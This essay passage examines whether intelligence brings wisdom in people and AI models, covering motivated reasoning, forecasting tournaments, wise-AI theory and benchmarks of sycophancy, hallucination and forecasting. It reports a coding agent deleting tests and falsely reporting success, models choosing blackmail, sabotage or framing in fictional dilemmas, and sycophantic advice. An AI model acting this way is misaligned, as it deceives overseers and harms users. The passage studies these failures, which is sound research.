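On the skin-cream problem, more numerate people were more likely to answer correctly. On the gun-ban problem, numeracy helped mostly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. Highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan and his co-authors explained that numerate people check the data more carefully when their first impression goes against their politics. For example,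 a numerate gun-control supporter who sees that crime seems to have risen will suspect a mistake and calculate the percentages, while a numerate opponent will accept the first impression.

The finding became well known, but the evidence for its most striking part was weak. That evidence came from comparing gaps between small subgroups, and such comparisons are imprecise even when the whole sample is over a thousand.

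Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. People again read the tables more accurately when the result agreed with their politics, even after the researchers controlled for their prior beliefs. But numeracy improved accuracy whether or not the result agreed with their politics, and more numerate people were no more partisan in their reading than less numerate people.

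Other experiments also fit poorly with the original result. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans interpreted data on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and similar topics. The two parties did about equally well on every version, so even the usual partisan gap did not appear, although Americans were arguing fiercely about all of these measures at the time. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, people judged two fictitious studies, and more numerate participants treated the two more equally. The data were too weak to show whether numeracy changed how strongly people favored the study that matched their attitude.

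The balance of evidence is now against the claim that skill with numbers makes partisans more biased. But the failure to replicate that finding does not show that skill makes them impartial. In the five-issue experiment, numerate people were more likely to read any given table correctly, yet they still did better when they liked the correct answer.

### Forecasting

Forecasting tests judgment on difficult questions about human affairs, and the forecasts can later be checked against what happened. Between 2011 and 2013, the Good Judgment Project, a research group based at the University of Pennsylvania, took part in a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. One question, released in November 2011, was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. Forecasters gave a probability and could change it as often as they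 liked until the question closed.

The researchers graded forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gave Assad a 75 percent chance of staying and he stayed, the score would be

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

If he had gone, it would be 1.125. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and 2 is the worst possible.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 questions. The average score was 0.30, better than the 0.53 that someone would get by always giving every outcome the same probability. Skill was also consistent. After 25 questions had closed, the researchers picked out the best 100 and worst 100 forecasters, and the best group stayed ahead for the rest of the two years.

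The table shows what went with accuracy. The signs are reversed so that a positive number means better forecasts.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | .49 |
| Working in a team | .30 |
| Time spent thinking before a forecast | .30 |
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | .22 |
| Political knowledge | .22 |
| Training in probability | .17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .10 |

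Intelligence helped forecasters a little, but its influence seemed to fade. Scores on a pattern-completion test correlated at .22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and .10 on the last 50. Mellers and her co-authors suggest that practice reduced the differences. Forecasters answered 121 questions on average and saw their scores whenever a question closed.

The figures for teams and training are the best evidence of causes, because Mellers et al. (2014) randomly assigned people to these conditions. Team members shared articles and criticized each other's reasoning. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the training, a module lasting less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years. Cognitive ability and practice also mattered in their data.

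Frequent updating had the largest correlation with accuracy, but part of that correlation reflects how the scoring worked. Scores were averaged over all the days a question stayed open, so forecasters who updated after each news report got credit for information that others ignored. When the researchers counted only first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared. Revising a forecast is still a kind of good judgment, and it takes persistence as well as intelligence.

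The low figure for open-minded thinking is surprising, because open-minded thinking seems closer to wise reasoning than anything else in the table. Researchers measured it with a seven-item questionnaire that asked people, for example, how much they agree that people should consider evidence against their beliefs. Most forecasters agreed strongly (the average was 5.9 out of 7), which left little room for scores to differ. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of 16 papers, reports correlations with accuracy of 0 to .15 for this questionnaire and mostly .15 to .30 for tests related to fluid intelligence.

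Forecasters' written explanations predicted their accuracy better than their descriptions of themselves did. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite two studies of these explanations. Forecasters who weighed competing considerations against each other were more accurate (correlations of .20 and .28), as were those who compared the case with similar past events (.18 and .32). In forecasting, at least, people who write in a balanced way are somewhat more accurate, which bears on the worry that raters of wisdom merely reward answers that sound balanced. Longer explanations also went with accuracy, though, so some of this may reflect effort. In a separate study of statements about company earnings, expressions of uncertainty went with *worse* forecasts.

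### Why another forecasting study found a much stronger link

The tournament figure of .22 comes from an unusual group. Everyone had a university degree, nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training, and they scored about as well as MIT students on a short test of reflective thinking. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,194 people a battery of cognitive tests and 36 forecasting questions. Overall test performance correlated much more strongly with forecasting accuracy, at about .67, and a smaller pilot with 170 people had produced .71.

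A narrow range of intelligence among the tournament forecasters can't explain the whole difference. By the usual correction for a narrow range, raising the correlation from .22 to .67 would require intelligence to vary four times as much in the population as it did among the forecasters, and even a highly selected group is not that uniform.

The tasks and tests also differed. Merkle's participants predicted future values of quantities from past values, on topics such as economics and entertainment, and stated how uncertain they were. This is closer to a numerical reasoning test than predicting whether a dictator will fall is. They did not follow the news for months or work in teams. Several of the cognitive tests also resembled forecasting, such as one on revising probabilities in light of new evidence. The most useful test used choices like the one between the two trays of marbles, and it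 alone correlated with accuracy at more than .50.

Related work suggests that such specific skills matter apart from general intelligence. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75 percent of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. Sensitivity to how often things usually happen and skill at revising probabilities predicted accuracy even when the researchers controlled for general intelligence. But the test also includes real forecasting questions, so some of its predictive power comes from measuring forecasting directly.

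### How far the pattern holds

The results on rationality tests and numerical forecasting fit the idea that more intelligent people tend to have better judgment when the answer can be checked. The results on myside bias fit the idea that intelligence does little to make people fairer. The political data tables are especially useful for testing both ideas because they have a correct answer that people may not like. In the experiment on five issues, numeracy predicted who got the answer right but not who favored their own side.

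The wisdom tests also fit this pattern to some extent. The Berlin paradigm correlates with intelligence at .224, and Grossmann's measure, which rewards perspective-taking and compromise, correlates with it less strongly.

But that figure is almost identical to the .22 from the forecasting tournament, where every question had an answer that anyone could look up. So the link between intelligence and judgment can be weak even when people can check the answers. Using a selected group of forecasters lowered the correlation, and practice and teamwork may have made up for differences in ability. Political forecasting may also depend partly on fairness, since a forecaster who dislikes Assad still has to take seriously the possibility that he will survive.

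The clearest exceptions to this pattern involve no opposing view. In an effect called anchoring, people give higher estimates of a redwood's height if they are first asked whether it is taller than 300 meters than if the first question mentions 50 meters. In *What intelligence tests miss*, published by the British Psychological Society, Stanovich and West report that anchoring and several other classic errors are largely independent of intelligence among university students when each student sees only one version of the question. A redwood's height is easy to check and nobody's interests are at stake, so if the pattern held, intelligence should help.

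Stanovich and his colleagues have an explanation that covers more of the evidence. They argue that intelligence helps people override a first reaction once they have a cue that they need to. For example, the argument "All things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; therefore cigarettes are good for the health" has a false conclusion that follows from its premises. When researchers explicitly tell people to assume that the premises are true and judge only the logic, more intelligent people are better at setting their beliefs aside. In the tuition task, researchers asked for arguments on both sides but gave no hint that an imbalance would count as bias, and intelligence made no difference.

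This account also explains why intelligence matters so much on the CART, where most items are visibly problems to solve, and so little for anchoring. It may explain the climate experiment too, because participants who judge two studies can notice that they are treating them differently. It fits the political data tables less well, because they look like test problems, yet numeracy did not shrink the partisan gap. Nobody warned those participants about the influence of their politics, and a warning might let the more numerate among them correct for it, but this remains to be shown.

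If Stanovich and his colleagues are right, good judgment depends less on whether an answer can be checked than on whether people realize what a good answer requires. Intelligent people may be able to judge fairly but fail to because it doesn't occur to them that they need to try. For example, when a judge tells jurors to disregard what they already think of the defendant, the most intelligent juror may do this best. But when she is at home reading about a politician she dislikes, nobody tells her to set her opinion aside, so she may not try.

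## Do the human findings carry over to AI?

AI developers keep raising the capability of their models, meaning how well the models perform on tasks of skill and knowledge. The research on people seems to warn that better judgment won't follow automatically. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, the psychologist Samuel Johnson says that nobody would give a toddler the nuclear codes, even if the toddler were the smartest person in the world. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument looks like this:

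1. Among people, wisdom depends little on intelligence.
2. AI models are like people in this respect.
3. Therefore, greater capability will not by itself give AI models good judgment.

The conclusion may well be right, but the human data support it much less than they seem to. One problem is that the evidence is about wisdom, while the conclusion is about good judgment, which is broader. Performance measures of wisdom correlate with intelligence at about .15, but scores on the CART, the test of rational thinking, correlate with it at about .70. Somebody who started from the CART would instead predict that more capable models will judge better. So the argument applies at most to the kinds of judgment that intelligence barely predicts in people, such as advising on a quarrel with no correct solution or treating both sides of an issue fairly.

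### Differences between people and changes over time

A correlation describes how people differ from one another, but developers want to know what happens when one system becomes more capable.

Between the ages of 5 and 25, people become far better at reasoning, and their judgment improves too. Wisdom researchers mostly study adults, and an IQ score compares a person with others of the same age, so correlations between intelligence and wisdom leave out nearly all of this growth. Intelligence might predict little about judgment among 25-year-olds even if better reasoning helped all of them develop it. Children also gain experience and self-control, so the growth in both abilities doesn't prove that better reasoning improved their judgment. But it does make Johnson's comparison less convincing, because a brilliant toddler is brilliant only compared with other toddlers, and no known toddler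 could outreason every adult.

Even among adults, a correlation of .15 could have very different causes. Suppose one standard deviation more intelligence directly adds .35 standard deviations of wisdom but also tends to bring .50 standard deviations more social status, and each standard deviation of status lowers wisdom by .40. The correlation would then be .35 − (.50 × .40), or .15. A model that became more intelligent without gaining status would gain the full .35 in wisdom. These numbers are invented, but Brienza and Grossmann did find that people reported less wise reasoning when they outranked the other person in a conflict. Alternatively, intelligence might have no effect on wisdom, and educated parents may tend to give their children both a large vocabulary and a good example of how to handle quarrels.

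The table shows how much wisdom someone of average intelligence would gain from three more standard deviations of intelligence. All four assumptions fit a correlation of .15.

| Assumption | Predicted gain in wisdom (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Intelligence causes wisdom, and the slope is .15 everywhere | .45 |
| Intelligence causes wisdom with a slope of .30 below the average and 0 above it | 0 |
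| The direct effect is .35, but status hides part of it | 1.05 |
| A shared background explains the whole correlation | 0 |

A gain of .45 standard deviations in wisdom would put an average person ahead of about 67 percent of people. If the relationship stayed linear, a gain of ten standard deviations in intelligence would add 1.5 in wisdom and put that person ahead of about 93 percent. So a weak correlation is a poor reason for pessimism about systems whose capability might rise by much more than intelligence varies among people. But it doesn't justify optimism either, because hardly anyone in these studies can have been more than three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and we can't tell from the data how the relationship continues beyond that. There is also no agreed way to express the difference between two AI models in standard deviations of human intelligence.

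### Rising IQ scores

Robert Sternberg, who proposed the balance theory of wisdom, makes an argument that avoids some of these problems because it concerns a rise in intelligence over time. IQ scores climbed through the 20th century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* puts the rise at about 10 points per generation. According to Mindful's *Are We Becoming Smart Fools?*, Sternberg argues that today's adults are near geniuses by earlier standards and have invented impressive technology, yet have made no progress on the world's hardest problems. He concludes that IQ tests must measure something other than wisdom.

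But nobody knows whether wisdom rose during the century, because the first wisdom test appeared in 1990. Sternberg infers from the state of the world that it didn't, but the state of the world depends on much more than how well individuals judge. New technology creates new problems, and wise people in rival governments may still fail to agree on who should cut emissions. There have also been successes, such as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperating to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War.

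Any gain in wisdom might also be too small to notice. At 10 points per generation, IQ rises 30 points, or two standard deviations, over three generations. If each standard deviation of IQ predicts .15 standard deviations of wisdom, wisdom would rise by .30 standard deviations, which would put the average person ahead of about 62 percent of their great-grandparents' generation. Sternberg's observation can't distinguish a gain of that size from none.

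The rise in test scores may not have been a rise in general intelligence, either. Flynn himself concluded that people are not smarter, "just more modern", according to Smithsonian Magazine. Boston Review reports that scores rose most on the most abstract parts of the tests, such as drawing inferences from patterns in designs. Those parts resemble tests of fluid intelligence, which barely correlate with wisdom. The 20th century may show only that getting better at pattern puzzles doesn't make a society wiser. That would weaken Sternberg's claim about intelligence but make his example more relevant to AI, because a model can also improve on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) by getting better at one kind of problem.

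### Reasons to expect better judgment from capable models

People often judge badly because they have something at stake. They reason less wisely when their own partner has been unfaithful than when a friend's partner has. A model has no partner, so it doesn't have that stake when it advises on either case. But developers can also train faults into models that studies of people wouldn't reveal. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) traces it to training on people's preferences, which often rewards agreeable answers. It is therefore doubtful that models judge as people do, and their judgment could be better or worse than the human findings suggest.

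Large language models first learn to predict human text, including advice columns, novels, court judgments and handbooks for mediators. To predict what a good adviser will write next, a model has to learn some of what good advisers take into account, and a more capable model should learn more. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave and why, uses words like "wisdom" partly because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default.

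Some of the human findings are also encouraging. Acquired knowledge is more closely related to wisdom than fluid intelligence is, and models are trained on far more text than any person has read. Intelligence also appears to be necessary for high scores on performance measures of wisdom, so a weak model may be unable to give wise advice however its developers train it. But human text contains plenty of terrible advice as well as good advice, and a model that predicts text well has learned to produce both.

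Some people go further and hold that wisdom is just a high degree of intelligence, which Chang calls the intelligence-completeness thesis. On this view, a truly intelligent agent would look far ahead, consider everyone affected and avoid irreversible losses, because all of these affect whether it achieves its goals. Chang concedes that smarter systems handle such matters better on average, but argues that intelligence only helps an agent pursue a goal, and that it takes wisdom to judge whether anyone should pursue the goal in that form. In one of Chang's examples, a user tells a coding agent to clean up a project, and the agent deletes the tests that would reveal errors, removes inconvenient files and reports success.

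The example doesn't clearly support Chang. A more capable agent might have understood that someone who asks for a tidier project still wants the tests, in which case the agent that deleted them lacked intelligence. The example would support Chang better if the agent had known this and deleted the tests anyway.

### Reasons to doubt it

Developers can most easily reward a model for answers they can check, such as a proof or a working program, but they have no comparable check for advice to a woman who is thinking of leaving her husband. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that AI systems have progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting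 papers.

A growing gap may only mean that performance on open-ended tasks is still improving, but more slowly. A bad research paper can also reflect a lack of skill instead of poor judgment. But if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the gap, progress in mathematics and programming is a poor guide to how well models will handle problems without checkable answers.

A deeper doubt is that an AI's intelligence may not determine its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and which turns the whole Earth into them. More intelligence would help it make more paper clips without giving it any reason to pursue anything else. If wisdom includes moral aims,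 such a machine could be extremely intelligent without being at all wise.

Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible and leaves open what is likely. A chef could have no interest in food, but most chefs are interested in it because of how people become chefs. Similarly, training on human text and preferences might make decent aims common in AI models. The thesis also matters less to people who doubt that wisdom requires moral grounding, such as Justin Brienza. On their view, the paper-clip machine might count as wise if it reasoned well enough about other people's perspectives.

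### Johnson and colleagues' theory

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), make a more detailed case that AI's wisdom has fallen behind its capability. The 11 authors include Grossmann and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The paper bases its theory on what wisdom is for rather than on how wisdom correlates with intelligence, so the flaws in the argument from correlations don't undermine the theory.

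In their view, wisdom helps people manage intractable problems, which analytic methods such as optimization can't solve. A problem may be intractable because it involves values that people can't measure on one scale, such as money and a relationship with a sibling. It may also be intractable because it is so unlike past experience that nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because finding the best answer would take more computation than is available.

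People deal with such problems using what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which suggest possible solutions. These include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal procedures such as a medical risk score. Strategies often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice in some situations. People therefore need metacognition to gather the information a strategy requires, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result makes sense.

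Perspectival metacognition is the kind that matters most here, and it is also the core of the common wisdom model. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who can't explain a patient's symptoms. She first recognizes that her usual methods aren't working, which takes intellectual humility. She then consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history, considers whether his expertise applies to this unusual case, and adopts his view. She could have followed either strategy, "trust your judgment" or "trust people who know more", and her wisdom lies in knowing which one suits this case.

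Johnson and colleagues believe perspectival metacognition is the "weak link" in current AI. They acknowledge that models have some basic metacognition, such as the ability to sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, to judge whether a step went in the right direction. But models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they have trouble assessing their own abilities and the strength of their evidence.

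The evidence for this diagnosis is incomplete. Inventing answers is a failure of intellectual humility, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can balance the interests of two quarreling siblings. Johnson and colleagues also rely partly on researchers having studied perspectival metacognition less than object-level strategies, which doesn't necessarily mean that models are worse at it. Most of the studies they cite on these failures date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

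Their doubts about training aren't limited to one generation of models. Training usually rewards a model's output and ignores the reasoning behind it, so an answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A model might learn to imitate a wise person's decisions in familiar situations without learning how that person reached them, and then fail in an unfamiliar one.

### Wise reasoning instead of the "right" values

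AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. Johnson and colleagues suspect that developers may also need to design AI systems to interact wisely with others, or perhaps do that instead of alignment. People disagree about values, so it is unclear whose values an AI system should have. For example, some people want chatbots to aim only for accuracy, while others also want them to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. Values have also changed a great deal in recent history, and building today's values into AI might prevent further moral progress.

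Johnson and colleagues therefore propose to give AI systems good strategies instead of the "right" values. One strategy would be to avoid any action that might be harmful according to any one of several conflicting norms. The system would use metacognition to find out what those norms are and to avoid overconfidence. They also want institutions to channel the behavior of AI systems, much as governments and markets channel people's conflicting interests.

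This still seems to require choosing values. Somebody must decide which norms count, and almost every action violates someone's. Suppose a daughter asks a model to help her stop her brother from taking their mother's money, and the brother believes that family members should never involve a bank or a lawyer. If the model followed his norm, he would keep taking the money. Balancing viewpoints also requires choosing values, because how much weight each one deserves is a moral question.

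Good metacognition could also serve bad ends, as it might for a skilled con man. Johnson and colleagues list the malicious use of wise AI as an open question, but they hope that wise AI would be cooperative, because people with wise metacognition are. Their own explanation of the human finding weakens this inference from people to AI. They suggest that concern for the common good may benefit people who deal with the same partners repeatedly or have a reputation to protect, but an AI system might have neither reason to cooperate.

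They also admit that AI wisdom may turn out very different from human wisdom. Human metacognition largely serves to save mental effort, and AI systems may have much more computing power available. They still argue that trying to build wise AI is clearly better than the status quo, in which developers race to increase capability without wisdom. That seems right for intellectual humility. But a system that adapts well to new situations and catches its own mistakes will also be better at achieving its goals, so it will be safer only if those goals are acceptable.

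Anthropic aims for both wise reasoning and good values. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) describes the current aim as "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually." Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that Claude's earlier constitution focused on explicit principles rather than situational judgment.

### Training models toward better judgment

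Experiments on Claude show that training can greatly change a model's conduct without making the model more capable. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, placed versions of Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. It could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The original model acted unethically 22 percent of the time on average. The researchers then trained it further on different kinds of examples:

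| Additional training | Unethical actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant also reasons about ethics and its values | 3% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with almost three times as much text | 1% |
| Conversations in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The advice conversations needed only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 85 million for the largest set of dilemmas. The model trained on them also behaved best overall on a broader automated audit. But training on dilemmas like those in the test can improve the test score without making the model behave better in other situations.

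People often give a friend good advice and then fail to follow it themselves, while Claude behaved better in its own dilemmas after training on advice to others. The result also fits Johnson and colleagues' proposal to train models on reasoning as well as answers, for instance by rewarding a model only when it chooses both the right strategy and the right output. But most people would readily agree that an assistant shouldn't blackmail anyone, so these dilemmas test basic decency more than wisdom.

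Training can reduce other failures too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general capability.

These experiments are better evidence about AI than any correlation among people, because the researchers changed the models themselves. They show that a model's conduct can improve while its capability stays about the same, but not that conduct would stay the same if capability rose.

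Capability may even have helped indirectly. To produce the advice conversations, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the trained model acted unethically 19 percent of the time instead of about 1 percent. Revising answers this well takes a fairly capable model, so more capable models could give developers better material for teaching judgment.

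But the lessons don't always carry over to new situations. Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside AI models at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Training on good reasons worked well against blackmail, but it may do less for a problem that the developers didn't anticipate and the training examples didn't cover.

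Greater capability may also make a model's reasoning harder to check. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If developers reward such a model for describing a wise strategy, it may learn to write the description while reaching its decision in some other way.

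## Do more capable AI models judge better?

Researchers can study this question by giving the same tests of judgment to models of different capability. More capable models make better forecasts and write fuller analyses of moral problems, but they aren't reliably better at admitting ignorance or disagreeing with their users. Those two abilities seem to depend more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is.

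### One score for capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested their suspicion that many tests that developers present as measures of safety really measure capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on the same scale, they calculated the weighted sum on which the models differed most (the first principal component). Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this single number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 scores. Psychologists derive a general factor of intelligence from the parts of an IQ test in much the same way.

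Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this capability score and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models tended to do better on the safety test.

| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing what is right or wrong in everyday situations | .82 |
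| Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| Calibration (compared with accuracy on a knowledge test) | .20 |
| Avoiding ethical violations in text adventure games | -.53 |
| Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | -.67 |

The first two correlations are about as high as the one between the SAT and ACT math exams, which are meant to measure the same ability. So a test of moral knowledge was almost another capability test. But the more capable models behaved somewhat worse in the games and gave in to users more often. Ren and colleagues suggest that capability may improve a model's knowledge of ethics without improving how it tends to behave, though they warn that researchers have to check this for each test.

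These correlations are imprecise because 26 models is a small sample and many of the models are closely related. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B, for example, come from the same developer and had similar training, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated models would. If all 26 models were unrelated, the confidence interval for the last correlation would run from about -.84 to -.38. If they provide only as much information as ten unrelated models, the interval widens to about -.91 to -.07.

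The 26 models also ranged in size from half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to well over a hundred billion. A trend across that range may not hold among today's leading models, which are far more capable than any of the 26. And developers change the training data and rewards from one model to the next, so a correlation can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of these changes.

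### Admitting ignorance

Calibration was only weakly related to accuracy among these older models. Their Brier scores correlated with accuracy at about .96, but a model can get a good Brier score just by getting the answers right. A test of intellectual humility has to measure how a model responds when it doesn't have the answer.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed a benchmark for this, *AA-Omniscience*, at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets zero for declining to answer. The net score runs from -100 to 100. The company also calculates a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right.

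In the results from early November 2026, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the model that knew the most was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68 percent of the questions correctly. But its net score was only 46, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the remaining figures follow from these:

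| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

(Rounding makes the second row add up to 101.) When Fable 5.1 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three, compared with about one time in nine for Carbon. Carbon is more useful if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good; otherwise Fable 5.1 is. A patient who asks about drug doses would probably want Carbon.

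The comparison is slightly unfair to Fable 5.1, because a model that knows more fails only on harder questions, where its mistakes may be harder for it to notice. But the two models' accuracy differs by only 9 points, which seems too little to explain such different hallucination rates.

Knowledge and humility don't always go together in other models either. Another Gemini 4 model, Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. But it wasn't among the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Command A+ had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 14 percent, though its maker, the Canadian company Cohere, doesn't make the most capable models.

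Still, the best results have improved on both measures. In April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, the highest accuracy was 57 percent and the lowest hallucination rate was 17 percent. By November, they were 68 and 4 percent, even though the company had removed the easiest questions. Developers can evidently build models that rarely hallucinate, but greater knowledge alone doesn't lower a model's hallucination rate.

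### Telling users what they want to hear

In the 2024 data, more capable models were more sycophantic. Training on people's preferences can't be the whole reason, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation (-.66) among base models, which developers have not yet trained to chat. A base model predicts how a text continues, and a more capable one may be better at predicting which answer would follow a user's stated opinion.

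Their test covered only agreement with a stated answer. Chatbots can also flatter people who ask for advice in a less obvious way, by approving of their actions. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters them while contradicting them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured this kind of sycophancy in 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They used another AI model to classify whether each response clearly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

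The models affirmed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than humans did. On general requests for advice, humans affirmed the user's action 39 percent of the time. According to a chart in The Decoder, the models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher, or 77 to 94 percent, which is at least about twice the human rate.

More affirmation isn't always worse, since some people who ask for advice have done nothing wrong. So the researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. They chose only posts where the forum's voters had decided that the writer was at fault. The models took the writer's side in 51 percent of these cases. They also affirmed 47 percent of the actions in a set of 6,560 statements about harmful behavior, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Reddit voters aren't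 infallible, and they mostly reflect American norms, but they are unlikely to have been wrong about half of these quarrels.

More capable models were not consistently less sycophantic. Mistral-7B, one of the smallest, was the least sycophantic on general advice, and a Llama model was the most. But eleven models are too few to establish a trend, and most current models are newer.

Sycophantic advice also seems to make users' own judgment worse. In one of the experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. On 7-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic version ended up about 1 point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. The experiment had no group that talked to neither version, so part of these differences may have arisen because the non-sycophantic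 version persuaded people that they were wrong.

Cheng and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint of the study that the sycophantic version was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. It thus encouraged people to reason less wisely, by the standards of Grossmann's measure. Yet participants rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model to please its users will therefore tend to make it more sycophantic, and greater capability may only help it learn what pleases them.

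The experiment also suggests that a capable model doesn't have to be sycophantic, because the researchers could make a chatbot more or less sycophantic without building a more or less capable one. The training methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's AI agents devised against sycophancy also support this. Developers can therefore at least partly control how often their models flatter users.

### Forecasting

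Models have become much better forecasters as they have become more capable. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its Brier scores run from 0 (perfect) to 1, rather than to 2 as in some versions of the score, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

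Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017. Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast fell from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd within a year, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

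The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar sites, which often concern one-off events.

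Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had made their predictions only once, in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. Teamwork and frequent updating were both associated with greater accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's tournament, so the human baseline was probably too low. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the Institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

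Good Judgment also asked whether the models were forecasting at all. ForecastBench shows participants the current market price for each market question, and a price of 36 cents on a one-dollar bet amounts to a forecast of 36 percent. A model can do well by repeating that number. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of 423,396 forecasts, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a model would get by copying the market price. In the scores below, perfect forecasts would get the maximum of 100.

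| Forecaster on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50 percent | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The test models did hardly better than someone who always says 50 percent when they weren't given the market price, and when they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was clearly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so copying doesn't explain why Cassi's system did about as well as they did.

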